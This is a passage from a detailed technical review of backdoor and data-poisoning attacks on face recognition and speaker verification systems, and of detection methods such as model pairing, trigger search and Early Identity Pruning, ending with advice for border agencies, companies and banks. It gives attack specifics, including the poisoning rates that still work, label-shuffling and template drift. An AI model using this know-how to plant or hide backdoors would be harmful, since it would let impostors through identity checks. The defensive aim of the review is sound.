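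In these experiments, the researchers added all the triggers to the photos afterwards, as digital patterns. Unnervik and colleagues point out that their method makes no assumption about the trigger, so in principle it should work for real glasses or a moustache, but they didn't test this. Sunglasses hide the eyes, which could make two clean models less certain of the face and cause false alarms for honest people who wear them.

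### Are better backdoors easier to catch?

Unnervik and colleagues suspect that more effective backdoors are easier to detect by comparing two models. A perfect backdoor would give Lee exactly Atkinson's embedding, so the two models would disagree as much as if they had received photos of two different people. A less effective backdoor might leave the embedding closer to Lee's own, and the models would disagree less.

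Their results give mixed support to the idea that better backdoors are easier to catch. If the idea is right, the large trigger should have the lower miss rate, because its average success rate was far higher than the small trigger's before the researchers discarded the failed models. At the 1% setting, the large trigger had the lower miss rate when a backdoored FaceNet was paired with the clean one (0.6–1.5%, compared with 11.1–13.2% for the small trigger). It had the higher miss rate in pairs with InsightFace (36.6–49.3%, compared with 32.4–33.2%) and in pairs of two backdoored FaceNets (31.2%, compared with 12.2%).

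This is a weak test either way. All the models in the pairing experiment had passed the same 80% criteria, so the remaining backdoors may have differed less in quality than the original averages suggest. The triggers also differed in size and position, and only six models had the small trigger.

A better test would measure, for each triggered photo, whether a real system would accept it as the victim and whether the pair of models would raise an alarm. Some photos counted as misses may be harmless. In one of the plotted pairs, the trigger moved the impostor's embeddings further from the victim's, so the backdoor would probably have failed to fool a real system. The miss rate for attacks that would have succeeded could therefore be lower than the published rate, but the paper doesn't report it.

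The attacker also needs only a match that the system accepts, not the perfect match that the idea assumes. Suppose the embeddings of Lee and Atkinson are 90° apart, and the system accepts distances of up to 0.25, or about 41°. An attacker who controls the training could aim for a point 41° from Atkinson, which is only 49° from Lee. The similarity between the two models' embeddings could then be as high as cos 49° = 0.66, where a perfect backdoor would give 0. If the system accepted distances of up to 0.5, or 60°, the triggered embedding could stay within 30° of Lee's. The similarity could then reach 0.87, and model pairing would miss the backdoor at the example's alarm threshold of 0.7. Nobody has shown that such a partial backdoor is practical, but the geometry suggests that a stricter match threshold would also make model pairing safer.

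### When both models have a backdoor

Both models can have backdoors, since Unnervik writes in his thesis that they "only need to not have the same backdoor". The backdoors can differ in the impostor, the victim or the trigger. If one model misidentifies Lee as Atkinson and the other misidentifies Anna as Ben, comparing them will expose both backdoors. The experiments partly support this, though pairs of FaceNets with different backdoors missed 12–31% of triggered photos at the 1% setting.

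If both models mistake Lee with the checkerboard for Atkinson, their embeddings will match and the comparison will not raise an alarm. Unnervik and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to put the same backdoor into two models from different suppliers. This is plausible if the attacker has to break into both suppliers, but much less so if both train on the same public dataset, because one set of poisoned photos could then reach both models.

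Two models with different architectures can still share a backdoor. In the experiments with worn objects, three types of network learned the same triggers from poisoned photos, with similar success for most of them. Models can also share training data. McNeely-White and colleagues' ten models were trained on only five datasets, and 6 of the 45 possible pairs shared one. Two brands may also be the same model under different names.

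Even then, the attack might fail. In Unnervik's experiment with 240 models, poisoning produced a working backdoor 39% of the time. If poisoning had an independent 39% chance of working at each of two suppliers, both models would have the backdoor about 15% of the time, and exactly one would have it about 48% of the time. The two outcomes are probably less independent than that, because some combinations of impostor and victim work far more often than others. An attacker who picked an easy combination could expect to get the backdoor into both models more than 15% of the time.

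A defender should therefore choose two models with different training data, not just different suppliers. This involves a trade-off, because the pairs with the lowest miss rates were FaceNets trained on the same dataset, and those pairs would have been the most exposed if someone had poisoned it.

The method can't detect some attacks. The master-key backdoor, for example, leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the two models would agree. The weight editing by Zehavi and colleagues does change the embeddings. In the earlier example with three numbers, it moved Anna's embedding from (1, 0, 0) to (½, ½, 0). Even if the translator worked perfectly for everybody else, her similarity would drop from 1 to 0.71. Depending on the threshold, this might raise an alarm for every ordinary photo of Anna or Ben, but nobody has tried it.

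### Which model is at fault?

A low similarity score shows only that the two embeddings don't match. Suppose the reference model's embedding matches Lee and the translated one matches Atkinson. The person at the camera could be Lee, using a backdoor in the probe model to pass as Atkinson, or Atkinson, using a backdoor in the reference model to pass as Lee. The score is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which model has the backdoor.

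The alarm narrows the investigation considerably. If both people are in the database, the operator has two names, one the impostor's and the other the victim's. The operator also has the photo, which probably shows the trigger. Anyone who can establish who was at the camera can then work out which model was wrong. An operator who already trusts one of the models can attribute the error to the other. Unnervik and colleagues recommend saving the photo and taking both models out of use during the investigation.

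Comparing three models could automatically identify which one has a backdoor. If models A and C agree about a photo and B disagrees with both, B is probably the backdoored model. Unnervik and colleagues propose this as future work but haven't tested it. It would fail if two of the three models shared a backdoor, because they would agree with each other and the clean model would be flagged instead.

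Comparing more models also creates more chances for them to disagree when no backdoor is involved. Three models form three pairs, so if each pair has a false alarm rate of 1% and any disagreement raises an alarm, the system could wrongly stop up to 300 of the 10,000 travellers each day. Raising an alarm only when one model disagrees with both of the others would reduce this number.

Pangelinan and colleagues measured the trade-off for name searches. In one database, with photos reduced to 18 × 18 pixels, the results were:

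| Number of models | Person in the database, but the models disagree | Person not in the database, but all models return the same wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 11% | 29% |
| **4** | 17% | 10% |
| **10** | 22% | 4% |

The middle column resembles a false alarm, and the last column resembles a miss. Adding models reduced one error and increased the other. The last column shows that two models can make the same mistake without sharing a backdoor, since both may pick the same lookalike. Comparing models may therefore be less likely to catch an attacker who chooses a victim with a similar face.

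### Replications and related work

The evidence for model pairing comes from one research group, Unnervik and colleagues, who presented it as a poster at a December 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A brief search in October 2026 found no independent replication, though one may exist. The code is public, so another group could repeat the experiment with stronger models and real objects as triggers.

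TrueBiometric, a more recent system from *From Detection to Correction*, relies on agreement among vision-language models. It never compares two recognition models, so it can't detect when one recognition model has mistaken Lee for Atkinson.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes an offline check in which a consumer protection authority measures the distance between a supplier's model and a pool of other models. The authority provides the training data and knows the architecture and training method. This makes the comparison much more controlled than one between two unrelated models, but the check is better suited to a regulator who can commission a model for testing than to a customer who downloads a finished one.

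## Do the findings carry over to other parts of the system and other biometrics?

The attacks carry over better than the defences. Researchers have planted working backdoors in face detectors, anti-spoofing networks and models that recognise voices. A backdoor in any one network of a face recognition system can be enough to let an impostor through, but most detection methods examine only the network that computes the embeddings, so they would miss a backdoor in another network.

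### False faces and shifted landmarks

The face detector is the first network to process a camera image. The alignment step relies on the landmarks it finds, so the detector's mistakes affect every later step.

RetinaFace, a widely used face detector, outputs 15 numbers for each of 16,800 candidate boxes in an image. Four give the box's position and size, one gives the confidence that it contains a face, and ten give the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to poison these numbers.

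The first attack creates false faces. The attacker pastes a square pattern into training photos and annotates it as a face with five evenly spaced landmarks. The trained detector then finds a face wherever the pattern appears.

The second attack shifts the landmarks of a real face. The attacker puts a trigger on the faces in the training photos and rotates their annotated landmarks, by 30° in the later experiments. If a face with the trigger has eyes at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the backdoored detector places them at (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, 0.5). The alignment step then levels these two false points, which tilts the real face by 30°. The feature extractor receives this tilted face, although it has learned only from straight ones.

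Neither attack targets a specific victim. Both rely on an accomplice who enrols with the trigger, as in the all-to-one attack described earlier. Two people whose faces the system has tilted in the same way may get similar embeddings. The match is even easier to explain with a false face, because both photos contain the same printed pattern and a clean extractor should give them similar embeddings.

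### Which backdoors survive the rest of the system

Le Roux and colleagues then tested whole systems, in the study whose latest version dates from January 2026. They combined two face detectors, two anti-spoofing networks and five feature extractors into 20 systems and tried 15 attacks, with a backdoor in at most one network at a time. The test images were 4,096 photos of 256 people, half of them live faces and half spoofs such as printed photos. They measured each attack by its survival rate:

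survival rate = D × S × M

D is the share of triggered faces that the detector finds. S is the share of those that the anti-spoofing network accepts as live. M is the share of the remaining pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that the system matches. For a wave pattern and a backdoored extractor, one system had a survival rate of 0.942 × 0.794 × 0.953 = 71.3%. The formula counts the anti-spoofing check once, although both the accomplice's and the impostor's photos have to pass it, so the survival rate is best read as the impostor's chance of success once the accomplice has enrolled.

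These are the results for one detector and one extractor (MobileFaceNet), combined with each of the two anti-spoofing networks:

| Network with the backdoor | Attack | With AENet | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | Shifted landmarks, wave | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| **Detector** | Shifted landmarks, blue square | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| **Detector** | False face, wave | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| **Detector** | False face, square of random pixels | 32.5% | 1.9% |
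| **Anti-spoofing** | Wave | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| **Anti-spoofing** | Glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| **Anti-spoofing** | Small patch | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| **Extractor** | Wave | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| **Extractor** | Small patch | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| **None** | Computed mask (FIBA) | 23.6% | 26.0% |

The most successful attack in the table is also the least dependable, because its success varies so much with the network that checks whether a face is live. AENet accepted 97.6% of the tilted faces with the wave as live, while MobileNetV2 accepted 1.6%. Replacing MobileFaceNet with any of the other four extractors changed little, with survival rates of 83–94% for AENet and 0.7–1.0% for MobileNetV2. A network can accept or reject an unfamiliar kind of image, and an operator can't know which it will do without testing it.

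The wave did better than the patches in nearly every row, but the researchers added it digitally, so its high survival rates apply most directly to services that accept uploaded photos.

Some systems also check whether a photo is good enough to use. In a separate test, a quality check accepted 90.3% of faces with the small patch and 70.2% of those with the wave, so it would offer little protection. The patch's survival rate was 51.3% in this test and 19.8% in the test without a quality check. An extra filter can't let more of the same images through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

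### When the extractor is clean

With a backdoor in the anti-spoofing network, the extractor is clean, yet the wave still made it match different people. The same extractors can be compared with backdoored versions that the researchers had trained to respond to the wave:

| Extractor | Different people matched, no trigger | Both with the wave, clean extractor | Both with the wave, backdoored extractor |
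|---|---|---|---|
| **IRSE50** | 0.7% | 21.0% | 48.0% |
| **ResNet50** | 1.8% | 64.7% | 95.6% |
| **MobileFaceNet** | 3.7% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| **GhostFaceNet** | 4.4% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
| **RobFaceNet** | 14.0% | 95.5% | 95.7% |

For RobFaceNet, the backdoor in the extractor added almost nothing to the wave's success. The wave covers so much of the face that it acts more like an adversarial example than a backdoor trigger. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers used spoof photos for the clean extractors and live ones for the backdoored extractors. Still, it suggests that a good part of the wave's success doesn't depend on a backdoor in the extractor.

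The first column appears to show false matches, although Le Roux and colleagues label it as the rate at which the system wrongly rejects genuine users. One of their extractors had collapsed and matched everybody with everybody, so its rejection rate should be close to zero, but the column lists 99.6%. If the column does show false matches, the systems ran at much looser settings than the one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 that the researchers use elsewhere. A stricter threshold would probably make the wave less successful, particularly on clean extractors, since nobody trained them to respond to it.

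A check on the embedding model alone can miss these attacks. A trigger search starts with aligned faces, so it never runs the detector, and weight analysis finds ordinary weights. Model pairing might reveal an attack, because two extractors could react differently to a tilted face, but they could also agree if both receive it from the same detector. Le Roux and colleagues expect model pairing to work against all-to-one backdoors in extractors, but they didn't test it.

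An operator could instead compare two detectors. The researchers measured how far each detector's landmarks lay from those of a second detector, MTCNN. The average distance was about 14 for ordinary faces and 126–150 for the landmark attacks that worked well, a large and easily measured difference. With a fainter wave, the distance was only 20, but the survival rate was also only 7.8%. The researchers used this distance to evaluate the attack, not as an alarm. For false faces, the equivalent check is whether the second detector also finds a face there.

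Defences for general object detectors might also help. Le Roux and colleagues note in their paper on face detection that recent work has concentrated on triggers that change an object's label or make it disappear. *ODPure* (2026), a newer defence for object detectors, also covers "ghost" objects, which resemble false faces, but its list of attacks doesn't include shifted landmarks.

### Poisoned photos are enough

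Voth and colleagues' open-set attack required control of the loss function, but Le Roux and colleagues found that an all-to-one backdoor doesn't. They took clean extractors trained with ArcFace and two similar margin losses and trained them further on data in which 5% of the photos were poisoned. When they put a trigger on random people's photos and labelled them all as one person, the attack success rate was 100% on all seven test sets for all five architectures. The extractors remained about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary photos.

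The attack was much weaker when the attacker couldn't choose the labels. A small patch on correctly labelled photos of one person succeeded at most 7.3% of the time in the extractors that trained properly. The wave trigger succeeded 6% to 84% of the time, and a large mask succeeded 100% of the time in the only extractor tested with it. Checking that the labels match the faces would therefore stop the small patch but not necessarily the larger triggers.

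The researchers also lowered the share of poisoned photos to find out where the attack fails. On MobileFaceNet, the small patch still worked at least 99.5% of the time when one photo in 2,000 was poisoned. At one in 10,000, it worked no more than 4.2% of the time. Training used batches of 1,024 photos, so a poisoned photo appeared in about one batch in two at the higher rate and about one in ten at the lower rate. The researchers suspect that the network forgets the trigger if poisoned photos appear too rarely during training.

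The researchers tried to build a trigger that matches many honest users by putting it on random photos and shuffling the names. This failed, but the attack could serve another purpose, because two people who both wore the trigger matched each other 95.5–100% of the time. This is probably because the shuffled names make the faces in these photos useless for telling people apart, so the network gives all triggered faces much the same embedding.

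### Tests with a real camera

The researchers printed their detector triggers on paper and held them in front of a webcam. The false-face attack worked reliably, with a survival rate above 95% when the accomplice and the impostor used the same pattern. In the landmark attack, the landmarks flickered between correct and shifted positions, and the researchers couldn't compute a survival rate.

They also trained an extractor to respond to an ordinary beige sticky note. In photos of ten people taken over two days, the survival rate was about 70% for two photos from the same day but only about 20% for photos from different days, probably because the light had changed. The second figure is more relevant, since an impostor would normally arrive some time after the accomplice has enrolled. The trigger also failed if a hand covered two of the note's edges or someone had drawn a large circle on it.

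### Backdoors in the anti-spoofing network

Anti-spoofing networks are easy to backdoor because they have only two possible outputs, "live" and "spoof". Le Roux and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training data by adding a trigger to spoof photos and relabelling them "live". When tested separately, both networks then accepted 99.9–100% of spoofs with the trigger.

In a whole system, the small patch had a survival rate of only 1.2% or 2.1%. These figures understate the danger, because the survival rate counts matches between different people who share a trigger, and an impostor who fools the anti-spoofing network doesn't need such a match. The impostor can hold up a photo of the victim with the patch on it, and a clean extractor should recognise the victim as usual. Even after detection and alignment, AENet accepted 43.3% of spoofs with the patch, and MobileNetV2 accepted 73.6%. If a small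 patch barely affects recognition, the impostor's chance of success may be close to these percentages.

An attacker can poison a training set without using visible triggers or wrong labels. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, researchers at Tohoku University use a neural network to hide features of one spoof image, a face shown on a screen, in photos of live people. The altered photos look almost unchanged and keep their correct label, "live". An anti-spoofing network trained on them learns to associate the hidden features with live faces, and it later accepts the original spoof image, which serves as the trigger.

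They tested this on two anti-spoofing methods, STDN and PatchNet, and two public video datasets. These are the best results with their own way of hiding features:

| Dataset and method | Live images replaced | Attack success rate | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SiW, STDN** | 50% | 100% | 12.7% | 19.1% |
| **SiW, PatchNet** | 60% | 100% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| **OULU-NPU, PatchNet** | 80% | 43.3% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

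The PatchNet result on SiW is the most worrying because a developer could not detect the attack from the error rate. With STDN, the error rate rose by half, which a developer might notice. STDN was also easier to fool because the only examples labelled as spoofs in its training data were printed faces, not faces on screens. When the researchers trained it on a wider mix, the attack no longer worked without damaging its accuracy.

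The attacker has to replace at least half of the live images, which rules out an outsider who contributes a few photos. The success rate covers only the chosen spoof, so it is weak evidence of whether other people's photos would get through. The researchers didn't test any backdoor detector. Activation clustering might work poorly here, because it looks for a small unusual group and the poisoned images would be the majority.

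### Recommended countermeasures

Le Roux and colleagues make a separate recommendation for each network. For detectors, they refer to their earlier paper. For anti-spoofing networks, they suggest existing defences for classifiers, which are easier to apply because the network has two fixed outputs. Neural Cleanse, for example, would need only two searches. For extractors, they recommend large datasets with many people and a limit on photos per person.

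Limiting the number of photos per person works by keeping the share of poisoned photos low. In a dataset of a million photos with at most 100 per person, one person's label can cover only 0.01% of the data, the rate at which the attack failed. That rate would probably change with the batch size, so developers shouldn't treat 0.01% as a safe level.

The researchers also tested a defence called Early Identity Pruning. They had noticed that a network learns the poisoned identity faster than the others, since a fixed pattern is easier to learn than a face. The defence therefore removes the person the network recognises best from the training data every 500 batches, until it has removed ten people. Across five extractors, the attack success rate fell to zero by about batch 3,000. The defence also removes about nine people whose images weren't poisoned, but the dataset contains thousands of people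 and the resulting model performs about as well as a normal one.

This defence takes a developer little effort, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model. It also depends on the poisoned identity standing out. In a one-to-one backdoor, most photos under the victim's name may be genuine, so the network is less likely to learn that name early. An attacker could also shuffle the names, as in the failed attack above, which leaves no single identity to remove and gets around the limit on photos per person. The shuffled attack used 5% poisoned photos, and it may need more poisoned photos than the ordinary attack.

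The attack could also be caught at enrolment, because the accomplice has to show the trigger there. Staff could supervise enrolment and compare each new photo with an identity document. A person holding a sticky note, or a stored "face" that is really a printed square, should be easy to spot. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that future work look for poisoned embeddings in the database.

### Voices

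Speaker verification, which checks whether a caller is the person they claim to be, works much like open-set face recognition, with recordings in place of photos. If the victim isn't in the training data, the attacker has no label to put on the poisoned recordings.

*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) gets around this by computing an embedding for each training speaker and using the embeddings to group similar voices. The attacker adds a different trigger sound to some of the recordings in each group, and the network learns to associate each trigger with a type of voice. A victim who enrols later will probably resemble one of the groups, and that group's trigger may then open their account. An attacker who doesn't know which group it is can try the triggers in turn, so a limit on failed attempts would help.

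A little geometry shows why groups are useful. Suppose a trigger has to match n people, and any two of them have a similarity of ρ. The highest similarity that one embedding can have to all of them at once is

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

| Similarity between different people (ρ) | Best similarity to all of 100 people |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0.10 |
| **0.25** | 0.51 |
| **0.50** | 0.71 |

One trigger can therefore get much closer to a group of similar voices than to 100 unrelated people. A defender can use the same formula to judge how exposed a system is by measuring the average similarity between different people and comparing the result with the match threshold.

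*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* reduces the group to one person, the training speaker who sounds most like the victim. The attacker poisons recordings under that speaker's name. This could work for faces too. Suppose a lookalike's embedding is 30° from the victim's, and the trigger moves the impostor to within 10° of the lookalike. The impostor is then at most 40° from the victim, just inside the 41° limit of the system in the earlier examples. So even ordinary poisoning doesn't require the victim to be in the training data, as long as somebody similar is. But the attacker needs a recording or photo of the victim before training.

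Two other attacks are designed to open any account with a single trigger. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) attacks the same type of network as Guo and colleagues' master key for faces, and also targets people who enrol after training. *MASTERKEY* (2023) was tested more broadly, on 53 poisoned models based on six types of speaker verification network. The researchers attacked 310 unseen people with each model and also tried the trigger through the air and over the telephone network. They prepared for this by simulating the distortions of a real room or phone line when they built the trigger, which sounds like normal speech.

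They conclude that the attack is feasible in practice, whereas Le Roux and colleagues found a 15.2% limit for universal triggers on faces. By the formula above, a universal trigger is easier to build if a model's embeddings lie close together or the system accepts looser matches. Either could explain the difference, but confirming this would require measurements on the models concerned.

All four papers propose attacks, and the detection rates for face models cannot be assumed to hold for voices. Model pairing should be the easiest method to transfer, because it needs only recordings to fit the translator and embeddings from two models. Trigger search would need more changes, because a patch on an aligned face has a fixed place, while a sound can occur at any point in a recording and changes when sent over a phone line.

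### Fingerprints, irises and gait

An attacker can also poison the training data of a neural network that computes embeddings from fingerprints, irises or the way people walk, to try to move one person's embedding towards another's. Many fingerprint systems instead use a fixed procedure to compare the positions of ridge endings and branches. This comparison involves no training data that could be poisoned, but the system may still use a neural network to find those points, and that network's training data could be.

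A trigger also works only if the sensor records it. A contact fingerprint reader records ridges, so a coloured sticker may not register, but a small scar-like mark might. Iris cameras usually work in near-infrared light, where a pattern obvious to the eye can disappear. In gait recognition, the trigger could be a bag or an odd step, and a search for it would have to cover a whole sequence of images.

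### Poisoning the stored template

An attacker can also corrupt the template, the embedding that the system stores for each user, without changing any of the networks. This doesn't require an insider if the system updates its templates, as some do after each successful login to account for aging or a new beard.

Suppose the system accepts embeddings up to 41° from the template and moves the template halfway towards each one it accepts. The attacker's embedding is 80° from the victim's, so the system rejects the attacker. The attacker then presents an altered photo whose embedding lies 40° from the victim's, in the direction of the attacker's. The system accepts it and moves the template 20°. A second photo, 40° from the new template in the same direction, moves it another 20°. The template is now 40° from both people's embeddings, so the system accepts either person.

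If the two people were 90° apart, a single template would be at least 45° from one of them. The attacker could get in only by locking the victim out, and the victim would probably complain. A system that stores several recent embeddings and accepts a match with any of them lacks this protection.

Checking the model can't reveal the attack, because the model never changes. The operator could instead keep the original enrolment embedding and measure how far the template has moved from it. A genuine user's template also moves over the years, so a large change would justify asking for a new supervised enrolment but wouldn't prove an attack.

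## Which detection method suits which situation?

The choice depends mainly on what the defender has access to. Training data makes it possible to look for poisoned photos, and access to the weights makes it possible to search the model for a trigger. A defender who sees only the outputs can do little more than compare them with another model's. The table below extends a comparison of eleven detectors by Unnervik and colleagues:

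| Method | What it judges | When | Needs the weights? | Data and other models it needs | Backdoors it suits | Main cost | Tested on open-set recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training set checks** (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn) | Training photos | Offline | Yes | The full training set, plus clean photos for SCAn | Those whose poisoned photos stand out | One or two training runs | No |
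| **Trigger search by name** (Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect, FeatureRE) | Model | Offline | Yes | Clean photos, except for DeepInspect | All-to-one | A search for every name | No |
| **Trigger search in embeddings** (DECREE) | Model | Offline | Yes | About 50 clean photos | All-to-one with a small patch | One search | On embeddings, but not of faces |
| **Weight comparison** | Model | Offline | Yes | The clean training set and many clean models | Any that changes the weights | Training the clean models | Doesn't use the outputs |
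| **Meta-classifier** (MNTD) | Model | Offline | No | Clean data and many other models | Those that affect the answers to its queries | Training the other models | No |
| **Blending** (STRIP) | Image | Run-time | No | Clean photos | All-to-one | Many extra model runs per image | No |
| **Moving a region** (SentiNet) | Image | Run-time | Yes | Clean photos | All-to-one with a patch | Several extra model runs per image | No |
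| **Vision-language models** | Image | Either | No | None | Any with a trigger that looks out of place | Several queries per image | Doesn't use the recognition model |
| **Model pairing** | Image, using two models | Run-time | No | Unlabelled faces and a second model | Any that changes the embeddings of only one model | A second model run per image | Yes |

The sources disagree about some of these entries. Unnervik and colleagues list clean data as required for model pairing, but Unnervik's thesis lists it as not required. The paper is right, because model pairing needs about 13,000 faces to train the translator and more to set the alarm threshold. None of these photos need labels, which may be what Unnervik meant in the thesis. The thesis also describes Neural Cleanse as expecting a one-to-one backdoor, which is evidently a slip, since the passage is about methods that assume all-to-one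 backdoors.

Model pairing can work without a model known to be clean, contrary to what Le Roux and colleagues write. In their experiments, pairs of models with two different backdoors caught 69–88% of triggered photos at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Why you can't rank the published figures

The miss rates of DECREE and model pairing don't show which is the better detector, because DECREE's rate counts models and model pairing's counts photos. DECREE missed 0.9% of backdoored models, and model pairing missed an average of 22% of triggered photos at its middle setting.

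If an offline check misses a backdoor, every later use of it goes unnoticed, whereas a run-time check that misses a triggered photo lets the impostor through once but can still catch the next attempt. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of being missed, an impostor who used the backdoor three times would avoid every alarm about 1% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the attempts involve the same face, trigger and models and so aren't independent.

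False alarms also have different consequences for offline and run-time checks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an offline check, which is run once per model, makes a customer reject one clean model in twenty, while a run-time check would stop one honest traveller in twenty every day.

The tests also used different backdoors. The triggers in DECREE's tests worked on almost any image. Those in the pairing experiments worked for only one impostor, so DECREE might have missed many of them. A detector can also look good or bad depending on its threshold, as model pairing did.

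A fair ranking would require running all the detectors on the same face models. Unnervik found seven software toolkits for backdoor research, including BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo, but they offer little for face recognition, and he found no ready-made poisoned datasets. Operators can run a small test by planting a backdoor in a spare model and checking whether the detector finds it. If it doesn't, its clean results are weak evidence that a model is free of that kind of backdoor.

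### What is an alarm worth when backdoors are rare?

Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and an offline detector catches 90% of these with a false alarm rate of 5%. All three numbers are assumptions. This is what happens to 100,000 models:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Clean** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **All models** | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

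Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, which is 1.8%, or about one in 57. In general, the share of real alarms is

d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

where p is the share of models with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would make one alarm in 12 real. But nobody knows how common backdoors are. If only one model in 100,000 had one, a detector with 5% false alarms would be right about once in 5,600 alarms.

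A clean result looks more useful. Ten of the 94,915 models that pass have a backdoor, so the risk falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. But this depends on the 90% detection rate. If the backdoors are one-to-one and the method can't detect them, it would flag only 5 of the 100 backdoored models, the same rate as for clean models, and pass the other 95. The risk after a clean result would then still be one in 1,000.

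### Do two detectors work better than one?

A second detector can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same rates as the first:

| When the customer rejects a model | Backdoored models rejected | Clean models rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One detector flags it** | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| **Both flag it, with independent errors** | 81 | 250 | 24% |
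| **Both flag it, and half of the false alarms are shared** | 81 | 2,498 | 3.1% |
| **Either flags it, with independent errors** | 99 | 9,740 | 1.0% |

Most of the benefit of combining detectors disappears if they share half of their false alarms. Two trigger searches could realistically overlap this much, because both may find the same accidental shortcut in a clean model.

Two trigger searches can miss the same backdoors. A one-to-one backdoor, for example, could easily get past both, so it makes more sense to combine one trigger search with a check that uses different evidence, such as the training photos or a second model's embeddings.

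### Should the check happen before or after deployment?

An offline check can catch a backdoored model before anyone relies on it, and the operator needs to run the check only once per version. But as Unnervik points out, a search for unusual behaviour inside a model is only as good as the data used to activate the backdoor. At run time, the attacker supplies that data.

I would run low-compute offline checks to remove crude backdoors, and add a second model at run time if an impostor could do serious harm.

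Unnervik and colleagues suggest that when the two models agree, the system could use the average of their embeddings. This may protect against the partial backdoor described earlier, which gets a match without an alarm by moving Lee's embedding 30° towards Atkinson's, which is 90° away. The average of the clean and backdoored embeddings would be only 15° from Lee's. It would be 75° from Atkinson's, which is over the example's 60° limit, so the system would not match Lee to Atkinson. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the system would also have to store averaged embeddings at enrolment.

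### A border agency with the weights and the training data

This agency can use every check in the table. A sensible order is:

1. **Check the names in the training set.** A face model from another supplier can compare each photo with the others under the same name. It should notice that a photo labelled "Atkinson" shows Lee, even if the backdoor is one-to-one. It will also flag ordinary labelling mistakes, and it will miss poisoned photos with correct labels.
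2. **Look for unusual groups of photos.** SCAn is the best candidate if the agency can confirm that a few thousand photos are clean.
3. **Search the finished model for a trigger.** If the agency also has the classification layer, it can run Neural Cleanse. At the 14.6 seconds per name measured on a smaller model, 10,575 names would take about 43 hours.
4. **Check the other networks.** These are the face detector and the anti-spoofing network.
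5. **Run a second model at the gate.** It should come from another supplier and have different training data.

The agency can also train a new model on the checked photos and use it instead of the supplier's. This avoids any tampering with the supplier's weights, even if no one detected it, and works even if the supplier withheld part of the dataset. But the new model will still learn from any poisoned photos that the first two checks missed.

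Clean results from the first four steps would be good evidence against mislabelled photos and against a small patch that works on anybody, but much weaker evidence against a one-to-one backdoor planted with correctly labelled photos, so the fifth step is worth the effort.

### A company that downloaded a model

A company that has the weights but no training data it can trust should start with the checks that take minutes. It can calculate the rank of the last linear layer, which would reveal the simplest form of weight editing. It can then run a search like DECREE's on its model and on several from other sources to see whether its own stands out. Weight comparison is rarely worth the effort for one model.

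A company that knows its users can also test likely triggers directly. Suppose it has 200 employees and pastes 50 objects, such as glasses and hats, one at a time onto a photo of each employee. Comparing each of the 10,000 resulting images with the other 199 employees takes 1.99 million comparisons, but the model only has to run 10,000 times. This is far quicker than a separate trigger search for every pair.

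At a false match rate of one in 10,000, about 200 of 2 million comparisons would match by chance. The company can discard pairs that also match without the object, or that match in a second model. The test covers one-to-one backdoors between employees, but not those involving an outsider. It also works only if the collection contains an object similar to the trigger.

If the company trains the model further on its own photos, it should repeat the checks on the final version, because this training can activate a dormant backdoor. A clean result means the company found no easy trigger in that version. The company should add a second model if the door protects something valuable.

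### A bank that sees only a vendor's interface

The bank can't read the model's weights, so it can't use most offline checks. MNTD would require it to train many models of its own. The bank's realistic options depend on what the model's interface returns.

If the interface returns embeddings, the bank can use model pairing. It would send a set of public face photos through the service once to train the translator, then run its own model on each customer's photo. If the interface returns only a score or a yes or no, the bank has no embeddings to translate. It can instead have its own model compare the customer's selfie with their ID photo, and accept the customer only if both models find a match. If the bank receives 2,000 applications a day and its model wrongly rejects 1% of honest customers, staff would have about 20 extra cases to review each day.

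Where it can, the bank should also require a live photo instead of an uploaded file. A live photo makes it harder to add a digital pattern, although some fraudsters can feed false images into a live check.

A vendor can replace its model at any time, and tests of the old model don't cover its replacement. The bank could send the same set of test photos every week and investigate if the scores change. Its contract with the vendor could also require notice of updates and let an outside auditor examine the weights.

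Months without an alarm show only that the two models have agreed about the bank's customers so far.

### What to do after an alarm

Taking both models out of use after every alarm, as Unnervik and colleagues suggest, isn't practical at a border gate with about 100 false alarms a day. The operator needs a way to sort the alarms first:

1. Send the person to a member of staff who checks their identity. Don't let them simply try again.
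2. If they are who they claim to be and neither model matched them with anyone else, record the alarm and let them through.
3. If a model matched them with somebody else, save the original photo, both embeddings and the versions of the models. Switch to manual checks or to other models.
4. Try to reproduce the match. If it disappears when the person takes off their glasses, the glasses may be the trigger. If it returns when other people put them on, the backdoor is probably all-to-one.
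5. Run earlier photos through a third model to look for past attacks, if the law allows the operator to keep them.

The second step is risky because the person at the camera could be the victim of a backdoor that somebody else uses. Repeated alarms about the same person are therefore worth investigating.

An alarm is easier to handle when the model isn't in use yet. The simplest response is usually to choose another model. In the example above, 56 of 57 such alarms were false, so a single alarm isn't enough reason to accuse the supplier.

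### What EU law requires

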